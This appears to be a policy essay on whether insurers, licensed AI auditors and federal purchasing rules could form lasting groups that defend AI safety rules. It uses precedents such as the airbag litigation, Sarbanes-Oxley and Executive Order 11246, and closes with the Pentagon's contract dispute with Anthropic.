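Car insurers once went to court to save a safety rule from a new administration. In 1977 the Transportation Department ordered carmakers to phase in passive restraints, meaning airbags or automatic seatbelts, which protect people without any action on their part. The department's safety agency estimated that the devices could prevent about 12,000 deaths and more than 100,000 serious injuries a year. Ronald Reagan's administration reopened the rule within weeks of taking office in 1981 and rescinded it that October.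 By then carmakers planned to install automatic belts in about 99 percent of new cars, and owners could permanently detach most of these belts. The agency concluded that the rule, which would cost $1 billion, might no longer improve safety much.

State Farm and a trade association, the National Association of Independent Insurers, sued. They had many allies in the D.C. Circuit case, *State Farm Mutual Automobile Insurance Co. v. Department of Transportation* (1982). New York's insurance superintendent joined the case, and Public Citizen, the American Academy of Pediatrics and the United Auto Workers, whose members built the cars, filed briefs against the rescission, while the carmakers' association defended it.

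The insurers won in the Supreme Court. Justice White (1983), in *Motor Vehicle Mfrs. Ass'n v. State Farm Mut. Auto. Ins. Co.*, held that an agency rescinding a rule must give a reasoned analysis for the change. The agency still believed that airbags worked, yet it had not considered simply requiring them. All nine justices agreed on that point, and five also found that the agency had dismissed automatic belts too quickly.

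The Court sent the matter back to the agency without restoring the rule. The carmakers urged rescission again. In July 1984 Transportation Secretary Elizabeth Dole instead "essentially reinstated" the standard, in the words of the Justice Department's *Brief for the Federal Respondents in Opposition*, with a phase-in from 1986 to 1989. The new version would lapse if states with two-thirds of the population passed seatbelt laws by April 1989. Insurers sued over that clause as well, and in 1986, about five years into their litigation over the standard, an appeals court ruled that the challenge was premature.

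They could do so because Congress had told the department to set safety standards and had let courts review any decision to revoke one. Justice William Rehnquist, writing for four members of the U.S. Supreme Court, called a change of administration "a perfectly reasonable basis" for an agency to reappraise its rules, as long as it stayed within the statute. By contrast, the president could cancel Executive Order 14110 without compiling a record or explaining the decision, so even an insurer with billions at stake would have had little to argue in court.

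State Farm also insured motorists, while the cost of the rule fell on carmakers. An insurer of AI developers that sought safety rules would be asking the government to burden its own clients. An insurer of hospitals, banks or other businesses that use AI would be closer to State Farm's position, because it would pay for accidents that developers could have prevented.

### Electricity, crash tests and reactors

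Insurers have also built institutions that support safety standards without a lawsuit. Fire insurers backed the laboratory that became Underwriters Laboratories in 1894, because they paid when faulty wiring burned buildings down. Two years later, fire underwriters founded the National Fire Protection Association, whose model codes have no legal force until a state or city adopts them. Most do, according to *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (2026), a report from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank. Insurers grade communities on how strictly they enforce their codes and set prices accordingly, which gives residents a financial reason to keep a strict code.

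Manufacturers now pay Underwriters Laboratories to test their products. Weil thinks this arrangement still works because the person who buys an appliance is usually the person it might hurt, so buyers look for the laboratory's mark. But many victims of an AI accident would be strangers to both the developer and the customer.

American insurers set up the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS) in 1959. It rates cars for crash protection, and insurers also lobbied to make airbags compulsory. According to IIHS's *Who we are*, its sister organization found that collision losses were 15 to 17 percent lower for cars with electronic stability control, which helps prevent skids. More manufacturers then adopted the technology, and the federal government later required it. Insurers could detect the difference because they had paid for so many similar crashes. They may eventually have similar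 data for chatbot errors and AI-assisted fraud, but nobody will have it for trillion-dollar catastrophes.

Nuclear power is a better test of how insurers handle rare disasters. The Price-Anderson Act of 1957 required reactor operators to carry insurance, capped the industry's liability and provided government money for losses beyond the private coverage. Insurers pooled their capital in what became American Nuclear Insurers, which employs nuclear engineers, inspects plants and charges more for those it rates as riskier. Its ratings correlate with the federal regulator's reports. Trout also cites a 1981 study that inferred from premiums that insurers were allowing for one serious accident in every 400 years of reactor operation. The government's estimate was one in every 20,000 years, but a later review of actual accidents found that the insurers' estimate was closer.

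Premiums include a markup for uncertainty, which would make any estimate based on them look pessimistic, so some of this accuracy may be luck. The pool's policy limits also protect it from the worst losses, and its maximum coverage has barely grown since 1957 after adjusting for inflation. The pool kept inspecting reactors despite its small stake in the worst case, which is some evidence against relying too heavily on expected-loss calculations.

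Congress has kept renewing Price-Anderson, most recently until 2065. But reactor owners benefit from the cap on their liability, so the law's survival is weak evidence that insurers could preserve a rule that the regulated industry wanted repealed. CSIS adds that a reactor accident happens in one place, whereas a flaw in a widely used AI model could produce claims from thousands of policyholders at once. Insurers' solvency depends on most of their customers not having accidents at the same time.

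### The market in 2025 and 2026

Most AI losses that insurers cover today fall under policies that do not mention AI, which the trade calls silent coverage. Insurers have begun to exclude AI from such policies. A standard clause removing generative AI from general liability policies became available in January 2026, and more than 60 insurance groups have filed to use AI exclusions. In April The Information reported that state insurance commissioners had approved over 80 percent of such requests. W.R. Berkley's version would bar any claim involving "any actual or alleged use" of AI. Filing does not commit an insurer to using an exclusion, and AIG has said it has no current plans to do so.

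New AI coverage is growing from a small base. Munich Re, a German reinsurer, has insured the performance of AI systems since 2018. Armilla, a specialist backed by underwriters at Lloyd's of London, offers up to $25 million per customer, and AIUC offers up to $50 million. AIUC requires certification against its own standard, AIUC-1, with outside evaluations every quarter. These limits are tiny for frontier developers. The Financial Times reported in October 2025 that OpenAI had coverage of up to $300 million for emerging AI risks, a fifth of the $1.5 billion that Anthropic agreed to pay to settle one copyright case. Both companies have reportedly considered captives, which are insurers owned by the companies they cover.

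CSIS worries that insurers are regulating AI by withdrawing coverage. Many businesses cannot operate without insurance, so an exclusion for AI can work like a ban, but it gives no guidance on how to make the technology safer. Its report recommends a shared database of AI incidents, a government backstop for the largest losses, and licensed private auditors whose findings insurers could rely on. Fathom, a nonprofit that promotes such auditors, sponsored the report.

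In *Insurance and the Law of Artificial Intelligence*, Sharkey and Abraham (2025) predict that fears about insurability will prove exaggerated or unwarranted. They expect policies that expressly cover AI to develop like cyber insurance, which grew from almost nothing to a $16.5 billion business in the United States. The two views are easier to reconcile than they look, because the growth of cyber insurance also began with exclusions, when insurers removed digital losses from general policies and then sold separate coverage for them. The disagreement is mostly about speed, and CSIS points out that the cyber market took about 20 years to mature.

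Coverage could also grow without making anyone safer. Trout lists Abraham, who is optimistic about the market, among the scholars who doubt that insurers reliably reduce harm.

### What cyber insurance did for security

Cyber insurers learned to operate profitably. In 2017 the NotPetya attack cost the industry about $3 billion, yet claims that year came to 32.4 percent of premiums, well below the 40 to 60 percent that insurers usually aim for. Claims surged in 2020 and 2021, which Trout attributes mainly to the pandemic, and then returned to normal. This shows that insurers priced the market as a whole adequately, with help from exclusions for catastrophic attacks, but not that they could tell careful customers from careless ones.

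The evidence on cybersecurity is weaker. According to CSIS, a 2025 study by Daniel Schwarcz and Josephine Wolff found that insurers competed on price and breadth of coverage, set shallow requirements and enforced them inconsistently. They also reimbursed ransoms, which arguably helped finance more attacks. Sometimes they supplied lawyers who stopped outside investigators from sharing their findings with the hacked company, because a written account of its mistakes could help someone sue. This reduced the insurer's liability but made another breach more likely.

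In *Healthy Insurance Markets Will Be Critical for AI Governance*, Trout (2026) replies that cyber insurers have recently improved. Many now scan customers' systems continuously instead of relying on annual questionnaires, and they have converged on requiring a few controls, such as a second proof of identity at login. Trout agrees with Schwarcz and Wolff that the market needs policy support, particularly disclosure rules that make incidents harder to hide.

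Cyber insurers' growing stake did not lead to a broad federal security law. Congress debated one from the mid-1990s into the 2020s but passed only narrow measures for particular sectors.

### Whether insurers have a reason to defend AI rules

It is hard to find an insurer that has done for an AI safety rule what State Farm did for airbags. The nearest examples are requests for better information. In July 2025 Kevin Kalinich of Aon, an insurance broker, told a Senate subcommittee that underwriting standards often serve as guardrails. A year later, 37 authors from AIUC, Aon, the insurers QBE and Generali, and other organizations including Anthropic and OpenAI called for a voluntary database of AI incidents at NIST. They had no binding rule on developers to defend, and developers can easily accept a voluntary database.

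These requests suggest which rules insurers would be most willing to defend. Incident reporting gives insurers data they cannot collect alone, and developers bear most of the cost. Executive Order 14110 gave insurers no comparable data, because developers sent their reports to the government in confidence.

Exclusions weaken insurers' incentive to defend safety rules. An insurer that excludes AI losses avoids the claims a safety rule would have prevented, without having to lobby for the rule. Car insurers did not have this option, because nearly every state requires drivers to carry liability coverage.

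Some insurers will keep a financial stake in AI safety regardless of what general liability policies exclude. Cyber insurers pay when hackers use AI to attack their customers, unless they exclude that too. Life insurers already plan for pandemics, and they would face claims from one that terrorists had started with an AI model's help. Neither group depends on AI developers for business, which puts them in much the same position as State Farm. They would still need to see how a particular rule affects their losses, which is easier with a seatbelt than with a test for dangerous capabilities.

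A mandate that barred exclusions would give many more insurers a lasting stake, but it would have to pass before most of them had a reason to support it. Weil proposes adding one to the FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan House bill from July 2026 that would require the largest developers to hire licensed auditors. Massachusetts began requiring car insurance in 1927, and nearly every other state eventually followed. State Farm sued over passive restraints more than fifty years after the Massachusetts law.

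## The case for licensed private auditors

A law that requires AI developers to hire outside auditors could create a profession with a financial reason to defend AI safeguards. Auditors would lose clients if the law were repealed, even in a year without accidents, whereas an insurer gains from a safety rule only if the rule reduces claims. Supporters of these laws usually make a different argument, that governments lack the expertise to check frontier models themselves.

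### Regulatory markets and private governance

Gillian Hadfield, a legal scholar, and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, proposed "regulatory markets" for AI in April 2023. A government would decide what level of safety it wanted and license private regulators to achieve it. Developers would have to buy oversight from one of these regulators but could choose which. The regulators would write the technical rules and compete for clients. The government would withdraw the license of any regulator that missed the government's goals.

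Dean Ball, a policy writer who worked on AI in the Trump White House in 2025, calls a similar idea "private governance" and likens it to bank supervision. In Ball's version, developers could opt in, and those that earned a certificate would get protection from lawsuits. Weil credits the nonprofit Fathom with turning this into model legislation. Fathom argues that the technology changes too fast for legislators to write perfect technical rules, so they should instead license competing verifiers whose methods can improve. American bills usually call these private bodies independent verification organizations, or IVOs.

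Whether developers must take part affects what the IVOs would later defend. A compulsory scheme requires every covered developer to keep buying audits for as long as the law stands. If the scheme is voluntary, demand depends on how much legal protection a certificate brings, so IVOs and developers would share an interest in keeping that protection, whether or not it made anyone safer.

### What the bills and laws provide

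The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) would require developers of frontier models with more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI development spending over three years to hire an outside auditor every year to check whether they follow their own published safety frameworks. Developers with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in spending would also have to retain a licensed IVO to judge whether the framework is good enough. King, a research fellow at the Foundation for American Innovation who supports the bill, compares the auditor's job to checking that a student answered the essay question, and the IVO's to judging the argument.

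The IVO would assess whether a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. At least every six months, it would send a report simultaneously to the developer and to a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security. The developer would have 14 days to explain how it will fix any problems, and the IVO would then have seven days to say whether the fixes are adequate. If the IVO found an imminent catastrophic risk, it would have 72 hours to refer it to the Commerce Secretary, who could suspend the model. Without such a finding, a bad report would carry no automatic penalty, and Fathom wants the government to have more ways to make companies close gaps early.

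| | Who picks the auditor | Who pays | Legal effect for the developer |
|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act (federal bill) | The developer, which must use a licensed IVO if it is in the largest class | The developer | No protection listed in the sponsors' summary |
| California SB 813, early versions | The developer | The developer | Immunity in one version, a presumption of reasonable care in another |
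| California SB 813, as signed | Any company that wants an audit | The audited company may pay | A court can consider the audit, but it does not settle the case |
| Connecticut pilot | The company, from up to five approved verifiers | Probably the company | Some help in court, without a complete shield |
| Virginia | Undecided: a state commission is studying the model | Undecided | Undecided |

The FRONTIER Act would bar the annual auditor from having a financial interest in the developer, and bar the developer from making payment depend on the audit's result. For IVOs, it would leave the detailed conflict-of-interest rules to the Under Secretary. The act would also override state audit rules for catastrophic risks, according to the *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Lori Trahan's office. The bill went to two House committees in July 2026.

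California's SB 813 originally offered developers legal protection in exchange for certification. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 813* (2025), an analysis of the March 2025 text, describes this protection as civil immunity for harms from certified models. CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026), a record of the bill's versions, includes one in which courts would have presumed that a certified developer had taken reasonable care unless the injured person proved otherwise. Weil objects that this kind of protection rewards developers for doing whatever earns the certificate, even when another precaution would reduce risk more cheaply.

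Legislators removed the shield, and the governor signed a much weaker bill on September 9, 2026. The final text, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), gives a state agency until January 2028 to set criteria for designating IVOs. It expressly does not require developers to hire one, so California's IVOs will have official status but no guaranteed customers. The state Senate had passed an earlier version 31 to 7 and approved the final amendments 37 to 0.

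In spring 2026, Connecticut enacted a pilot to test whether outside verifiers could check compliance with the state's AI and privacy laws (Connecticut General Assembly, 2026). It therefore covers problems more ordinary than catastrophic risk. In the same session, the state replaced the pilot with provisions that *OLR Bill Analysis sHB 5222* (Connecticut Office of Legislative Research, 2026) calls substantially similar. BABL AI, an audit firm, gives a starting date of July 1, 2027.

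Illinois has gone further than any of these states toward creating paid work. In May 2026 its legislature passed SB 315, which requires large frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to hire outside auditors every year. OpenAI and Anthropic supported it, according to *SB 813* (2026), a July analysis of the California bill by that state's Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection.

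### What happened after Sarbanes-Oxley

Financial auditing is the best test of whether an audit requirement creates its own defenders. Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act in July 2002, after accounting frauds at the energy company Enron and the telephone company WorldCom. In 2000, Enron had paid its auditor, Arthur Andersen, $25 million for audit work and $27 million for other services. The act banned audit firms from selling most consulting services to companies they audit. It also created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which inspects audit firms and can fine or bar them. Section 404 required managers to assess their company's controls against accounting errors and fraud, and required outside auditors to check that assessment.

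The accounting profession lobbied against parts of the bill but then earned a great deal from it. In a 2005 survey by Financial Executives International, companies with average revenue of about $5 billion reported spending an average of $4.36 million on their first year under Section 404. Much of this went to auditors, and some went to staff and software. A Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) study found that the average annual cost for companies subject to the outside check fell from $2.87 million to $2.33 million after regulators relaxed the requirements in 2007.

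Small companies complained most, because their costs were larger relative to their revenue. The SEC kept postponing the outside check for companies with less than $75 million in publicly traded shares. When Congress considered making that exemption permanent, the Center for Audit Quality, which represents audit firms, opposed it alongside investor groups. Congress still included the exemption in the Dodd-Frank financial reform law in 2010. Two years later, it exempted many newly public companies for up to five years. In 2020 the SEC exempted most companies with revenue under $100 million.

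Audit firms were willing to oppose something many of their clients wanted, which is some reason to hope AI auditors would too. But they could not stop Congress from narrowing the requirement for an outside check, which still applies to the larger companies that pay the highest fees.

The oversight board has had different defenders. A small Nevada audit firm and a free-market group challenged its constitutionality, and in 2010 the Supreme Court made its members easier to remove but left the board in place. In 2025 the House passed a budget bill that would have abolished the board and given its work to the SEC. Investor groups objected, but the proposal failed because the Senate parliamentarian ruled that it did not belong in a budget bill. Companies would still have had to buy audits if the board had been abolished, so audit firms had much less income at stake than in the fight over Section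 404. An IVO would likewise have a stronger reason to defend the rule that developers must hire it than to defend the official who can revoke its license.

In a 2014 review of more than 120 studies of Sarbanes-Oxley, John Coates and Suraj Srinivasan found that the act had survived its first decade almost intact. It is hard to say how much auditors contributed, because investors also wanted the law, repeal needed an act of Congress, and large companies had already paid to set up their controls. Accounting was also an old, well-organized profession in 2002, and federal law had required public companies to have audits since the 1930s. A new AI audit requirement would have to survive its first years without an established profession or an earlier mandate to build on.

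### Auditors chosen by the companies they judge

Weil objects to letting developers choose and pay their auditors, an arrangement that resembles how credit-rating agencies worked before the 2008 financial crisis. Banks that created mortgage securities paid an agency to rate them and could go elsewhere if they expected a better rating. Moody's gave its top rating to nearly 45,000 mortgage-related securities between 2000 and 2007, according to the federal commission that investigated the crisis. Moody's eventually downgraded 83 percent of the mortgage securities it had rated triple-A in 2006. Competition made the problem worse, because a strict agency could lose business to a lenient one.

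This is especially awkward for regulatory markets, which rely on competition to improve quality. King replies that a verifier would lose its reputation and its license for biased or shoddy work. But King's examples of verifiers that developers would avoid are slow, incompetent or expensive ones. A developer could avoid all of those and still prefer a lenient one.

The threat to the license is more substantial. Under the FRONTIER Act, the Under Secretary must revoke it if models that the IVO verified fail to reach acceptable levels of risk mitigation. An IVO can keep its license by showing that it reported the problem and recommended an adequate fix that the developer failed to make, so it has a good reason to document the problems it finds.

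Weil doubts that the government could use this power well, since it would need the same expertise it hired private verifiers to supply. The accounting board's experience shows that the problem is real but may be manageable. In 2023 its inspectors found that auditors had lacked enough evidence for their opinion in about 46 percent of the audits the board examined. The inspectors deliberately select riskier audits, so the overall rate is probably lower, but they were able to find the failures. Firms are harder to punish when there are few of them. Andersen's collapse left four large audit firms, and when prosecutors decided not to indict KPMG over tax shelters in 2005, many observers attributed the decision to fear of losing another. With only two or three licensed IVOs, revoking one license could leave a developer with nobody qualified to assess it.

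Lawsuits would add little pressure on IVOs to be careful. The FRONTIER Act makes a licensed IVO immune from claims over a catastrophe involving a model it assessed, unless victims can show by clear and convincing evidence that its willful misconduct caused death or serious injury. An IVO that was merely careless would owe them nothing. Some protection may be necessary to attract firms, since one large judgment could bankrupt a small one.

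Assigning auditors would deal with the conflict more directly. Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan tested this in Gujarat, India, where industrial plants had chosen and paid their own pollution auditors. In a two-year experiment covering 473 plants, the researchers randomly assigned auditors to about half of them, paid the auditors from a central fund and had some readings rechecked. These auditors were 80 percent less likely to falsely report that a plant met the limit, and the plants they audited reduced pollution. Because the experiment changed several things at once, assignment alone may not explain the whole effect, but the results are strong evidence that how auditors are hired affects what they report.

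Congress has been reluctant to stop companies from choosing who evaluates them. In 2010 the Senate voted 64 to 35 for a board that would assign rating agencies to new securities, but the final Dodd-Frank law only told the SEC to study the idea, and the SEC never adopted it. The FRONTIER Act also leaves the choice with developers, although the Under Secretary could order extra assessments to check an IVO's findings. Anthropic's policy framework of June 2026, quoted in the Assembly committee's analysis, suggests government or pooled funding so that evaluators do not depend on any one developer.

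Even an honest auditor needs to see the evidence. The FRONTIER Act guarantees IVOs timely access to unredacted records, staff and systems, and requires them to report any material limits on what they could see. Germer (2026), in *The accounting lesson Congress still hasn't applied to AI*, argues that developers should also keep records as events happen, because oversight otherwise begins too late. An auditor who gets access in 2028 will have trouble finding out why a company released a model in 2027 if nobody recorded the reasons at the time.

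### The AI audit trade today

AI auditing is too new and loosely defined for its size to be measured reliably. The California Chamber of Commerce and three technology trade groups called the auditing ecosystem "virtually non-existent" when they opposed a 2025 state bill to regulate AI auditors. They had an interest in that conclusion, but supporters of the FRONTIER Act also expect much of the market to appear only after the bill passes. The act would require the Government Accountability Office to report annually on how many licensed IVOs exist, whether they can meet demand and how independent they are.

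AI auditors lobby a little. Eticas, which sells audits of algorithms, registered support for SB 813, as did a company called Meridian Governance. But the bill's sponsor was Fathom, which says it is funded by philanthropists and takes no corporate donations. The main campaign for an audit profession therefore comes from people who would not earn fees from it, and it could end if donors moved to another cause.

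Accountants are better organized and have begun to take an interest. An earlier draft of SB 813 gave a seat on a proposed AI safety commission to the head of the state's accountancy board, which regulates the profession. The Assembly committee's amendments gave the seat instead to a practicing accountant who would represent the profession. The final law dropped the commission but requires the agency to follow existing audit standards where practicable. Large accounting firms would bring lobbyists and long experience defending required audits, though AI work might be too small a part of their business for them to spend much defending it.

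The FRONTIER Act would create few clients for IVOs at first, because very few companies have the revenue and spending to need one. King points out that a laboratory could spend well over $10 billion and still be exempt if it had no revenue. Sarbanes-Oxley gave auditors thousands of clients, so they could risk losing one over a bad report, but an IVO with two clients could lose half its income that way.

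The absence of auditors already makes audit requirements harder to pass. The Assembly committee lists four California AI bills whose earlier versions required independent audits, including SB 53, the state's 2025 law on frontier models. None of those requirements became law. The committee concluded that the main obstacle was the lack of rules on who may audit and by what standards. SB 813 is an attempt to set those rules first, so that a later bill requiring audits would have at least some qualified auditors to support it.

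## The case for government purchasing rules

The federal government is already a very large customer of AI companies, while licensed AI auditors would start with few clients. The government spends more than $750 billion a year on purchases, including over $100 billion on information technology, according to BABL AI's *OMB Issues New Guidance for Responsible AI Acquisition in U.S. Government*. It can attach safety conditions to that money without passing a law to regulate developers. A developer that sells the same model to agencies and private customers may find it cheaper to meet the conditions for everyone than to maintain two versions.

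These conditions could apply to most of the AI that agencies use. FedScoop reported that Jason Miller, then deputy director of the White House budget office, told reporters in 2024 that agencies would probably either buy AI or have contractors build it.

### Why a purchasing rule might last

A clause in a signed contract binds the vendor until the contract ends or the two sides change it, even if the policy behind it has ended. Career contracting officers, who keep their jobs when a new president takes office, put the required clauses into new contracts. Many of these clauses come from the Federal Acquisition Regulation, the government-wide purchasing rulebook. Officials normally have to publish a proposed change and take comments before amending it.

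Vendors that have already paid to comply with purchasing rules are the most likely to defend them. A company that has built a testing program cannot get its money back if the government drops the requirement, and it may then lose contracts to cheaper rivals that never built one.

FedRAMP, the federal security program for cloud computing, is an encouraging precedent. The budget office created it with a purchasing memo in 2011, and vendors often spend heavily to get its approval. The program survived changes in the president's party in 2017 and 2021, and Congress put it into statute in December 2022. Vendors' investments may explain only part of its survival, because agencies wanted secure cloud services anyway.

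### What the 2025 memos kept

The Biden administration's Office of Management and Budget (OMB) issued two memos on federal AI in 2024. *Advancing Governance, Innovation, and Risk Management for Agency Use of Artificial Intelligence* (M-24-10) covered how agencies use AI. *Advancing the Responsible Acquisition of Artificial Intelligence in Government* (M-24-18), by OMB director Young (2024), set out what agencies should demand from vendors. On April 3, 2025, the Trump administration replaced them with M-25-21 on use and M-25-22 on purchasing, the latter titled *Driving Efficient Acquisition of Artificial Intelligence in Government* (Vought, 2025).

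| Subject | 2024 memos | 2025 memos |
|---|---|---|
| Systems that need extra care | "Rights-impacting" and "safety-impacting" AI | Renamed: one "high-impact" category |
| Impact assessments, testing and monitoring | Required for those systems | Kept |
| AI that does not meet the minimum practices | Agencies must stop using it by December 1, 2024, unless they have a waiver or extension | Kept, with a deadline of April 2026 |
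| Waivers | Agencies publish a summary with reasons | Kept |
| Appeals for people affected by a decision | Required for rights-impacting AI, with exceptions | Kept |
| Discrimination | Agencies test for disparities between demographic groups and reduce them | Separate duty dropped; agencies still consider civil rights risks |
| Agency's right to test a vendor's product | Required, using the agency's own data | Kept, in nearly the same words |
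| Training on agency data | Vendors need the agency's consent | Kept for nonpublic data |
| Dependence on one vendor | Contracts must make switching easier | Kept |
| Serious incidents | Vendors report them within 72 hours, or promptly according to severity | Dropped |
| General-purpose generative AI | Vendors label realistic synthetic media and share red-team results | Dropped |
| Existing contracts | Agencies amend those that affect rights or safety | Only new contracts and renewals, after 180 days |
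| American-made AI | No preference | Added: agencies should buy as much of it as possible |

The federal chief information officer, quoted by the White House (2025), blamed slow AI adoption on "unnecessary bureaucracy and outdated procurement processes." Even so, the new memos kept much of the old structure. An analyst at the Center for Democracy and Technology told Biometric Update that they preserved the core of AI governance. The Federation of American Scientists finds similar elements in the old and new memos on AI use, but describes the new one as more flexible and more dependent on each agency's choices.

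Most of the purchasing terms that survived protect the agency as a customer. Whichever party is in power, an agency wants to know whether a product works, keep control of its data and be able to change suppliers. The terms that disappeared mostly benefited the public more than the agency. They included a term under which vendors would share red-team results, the closest thing in either purchasing memo to a frontier safety requirement. The 2024 memo encouraged agencies to ask that these results cover chemical, biological and nuclear information. Incident reporting was an exception, since it disappeared even though it would have helped the agency too.

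Vendors had little time to develop a stake in the terms that were dropped. The red-teaming and labeling requirements applied to contracts solicited on or after March 23, 2025, 180 days after Young signed the memo. Vought rescinded the memo eleven days later. Incident reporting was in force slightly longer, because it applied from December 2024 to contracts affecting rights or safety. The memos are therefore a poor test of whether vendors would defend a rule once they had paid to comply with it.

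The survival of the other terms is also weak evidence about vendors' influence. Both purchasing memos implement the Advancing American AI Act of 2022, which requires the budget office to make AI contracts follow its guidance. They also build on principles that Trump himself set out in a December 2020 executive order.

### New conditions in 2025 and 2026

The Trump administration soon used purchasing for a goal of its own. In July 2025 the president signed an order titled "Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government," and that December the budget office followed it with memo M-26-04. Agencies must now require the large language models they buy to be truthful and ideologically neutral. Vendors must supply documents such as their acceptable use policies and summaries of how their models work, and give users a way to report bad outputs. Under the order, a vendor that breaks these terms and fails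 to fix the problem can lose the contract and have to pay for removing its model.

The General Services Administration (GSA), which negotiates contracts that many agencies use, went further on March 6, 2026. Contracting officers would have had to insert its draft clause, *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), in AI contracts. The clause would have overridden vendors' terms of service and given the government a license to use the system for "any lawful Government purpose," according to Crowell & Moring's *AI for Government* (2026). Sheppard Mullin's *GSA’s New Proposed “American AI” Clause for Schedule Contracts* (2026) notes that GSA released the draft through a routine update to its contracts, avoiding the usual rulemaking process. Contractors initially had a week to comment.

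In June GSA published a revised version that retreated from the broad license. According to Crowell & Moring's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026), it also protected trade secrets, capped what a vendor would pay for removing its system and gave vendors a chance to fix problems before losing a contract. The clause was still a proposal on August 3, when the Coalition for Common Sense in Government Procurement submitted its *Comments on Proposed GSA Clause, GSAR 552.239-7001* (2026). Contractors evidently watch purchasing rules closely and are organized enough to respond. But the concessions in the June draft protected contractors' property and limited their costs, so they are not evidence that contractors would defend a safeguard that benefits the public.

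### The rise and fall of Executive Order 11246

The best-known case of contractors defending a rule on their own conduct is Executive Order 11246, which President Lyndon Johnson signed in September 1965. It prohibited federal contractors from discriminating by race, color, religion or national origin, and required them to take "affirmative action" to ensure equal treatment. Johnson added sex to the list in 1967. By the early 1970s the Labor Department required larger contractors to compare their workforces with the pool of available workers and set numerical goals for hiring women and minorities. Contractors that refused to comply could lose their federal business, but the government rarely imposed that penalty.

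The order was vague about what counted as compliance, so personnel specialists could help define it. In *Inventing Equal Opportunity* (2009), the sociologist Frank Dobbin describes how they designed hiring and promotion systems to satisfy the government, then persuaded executives that these systems were also good management. Companies created equal-opportunity offices, whose staff owed their careers partly to the order.

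These investments mattered in 1985, when Attorney General Edwin Meese's Justice Department drafted a replacement order that would have stopped the government from requiring numerical goals. The draft leaked that August. Labor Secretary William Brock, whose department ran the program, opposed the order. So did civil rights groups, many members of Congress from both parties and the National Association of Manufacturers, which represented many of the large companies covered by the program. In a survey from that period of about 130 chief executives of large companies, roughly 95 percent said they would keep numerical goals whatever the government did. Construction contractors, who had long complained about the program, supported the order. Reagan never signed it, and by the end of 1986 the effort had stalled.

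Large employers had reasons to prefer the existing order. They had already paid for their compliance systems, and hiring goals helped them defend against discrimination suits by women or minority workers. Without the federal requirement, a company that kept its goals would be more exposed to suits from white men. The survey suggests that employers gave up little by supporting the order, since most planned to do the same things without it.

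Employers preserved the order's text, but its effects weakened. The Labor Department enforced it less vigorously under Reagan. The economist Jonathan Leonard found that Black employment grew faster at contractors than at other companies in the late 1970s, but not in the 1980s.

Trump revoked the order on January 21, 2025, his second day back in office, and let contractors follow the old rules for another 90 days. Large employers did not mount a campaign like the one in 1985.

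Some of the change had happened inside companies. Erin Kelly and Dobbin traced how equal-opportunity specialists responded to weak enforcement in the 1980s by presenting their work as diversity management and justifying it as good for business. This helped them keep their jobs, but it also made their programs less dependent on the federal order. By 2025 many of these specialists had more reason to defend diversity programs in general than to defend the old contracting rule.

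The legal risks had changed too. In 2023 the Supreme Court ruled against race-conscious admissions at Harvard and the University of North Carolina. The decision did not cover employment, but it encouraged challenges to corporate diversity programs. Companies including Ford and Walmart had cut back such programs before Trump took office. The revoking order added to the risk by requiring contractors to certify that they ran no illegal diversity programs, and a false statement could make them liable for fraud. It also required agencies to propose large organizations to investigate, so a company that publicly defended the old rule could have attracted legal scrutiny.

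Employers also had less time and fewer allies in government in 2025, when the president acted almost immediately and no cabinet member publicly resisted. The 1985 leak had given them months to work with a sympathetic labor secretary. It is hard to say which of these differences mattered most, but vendors' support for a rule clearly depends on more than the money they have already spent. The rule must also keep reducing their legal risk, and they must be able to defend it without angering their customer.

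Some effects of the order may outlast it. The economist Conrad Miller (2017) found that the Black share of a workplace's employees kept growing after the contractor rules stopped applying there. Miller attributes this partly to better methods of screening applicants, which employers had no reason to abandon. AI vendors might similarly keep a testing system that improved their products, but they would have less reason to keep sending the results to the government.

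### When the buyer wants fewer limits

Government can also use its purchasing power to remove safeguards. The Defense Department, which now calls itself the Department of War, began using Anthropic's Claude models in 2024. Anthropic relaxed some of its terms for national security customers but kept contractual bans on using Claude for lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans.

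In January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told the department to put "any lawful use" language into its AI contracts. On February 24 he gave Anthropic three days to accept such a term, and the company refused on February 26, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), which takes the sequence from a later court opinion. By March 3 Trump and Hegseth had designated Anthropic a supply chain risk, ordered every federal agency to stop using its products and banned defense contractors from doing any business with it, even business unrelated to the military. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) recounts these actions and calls the government's record for them "slim." The Defense Department also canceled its contracts with the company, according to The Volokh Conspiracy's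 *Circuit Declines to Stay Department of War's "Supply-Chain Risk" Designation of Claude* (2026).

The department's supporters argue that the military cannot depend on a supplier that decides which lawful operations its product may support. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, accepts that a company may criticize the government and decline its business, but thinks the California court gave too little weight to this operational uncertainty. This argument has some merit, because elected officials are accountable for military policy in a way that a vendor is not. Safeguards in a vendor's terms also last only while the buyer tolerates them or has no acceptable alternative.

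Organized groups supported Anthropic in court. *Consent Amici Curiae Brief of Industry Trade Associations in Support of Petitioner* (2026) backed it in the D.C. Circuit, and the Foundation for Individual Rights and Expression's *Brief of Amici Curiae* (2026), joined by the Electronic Frontier Foundation and the Cato Institute, backed it in California. Free-speech groups and trade associations have reasons to oppose government retaliation against a company whether or not they share its views on autonomous weapons.

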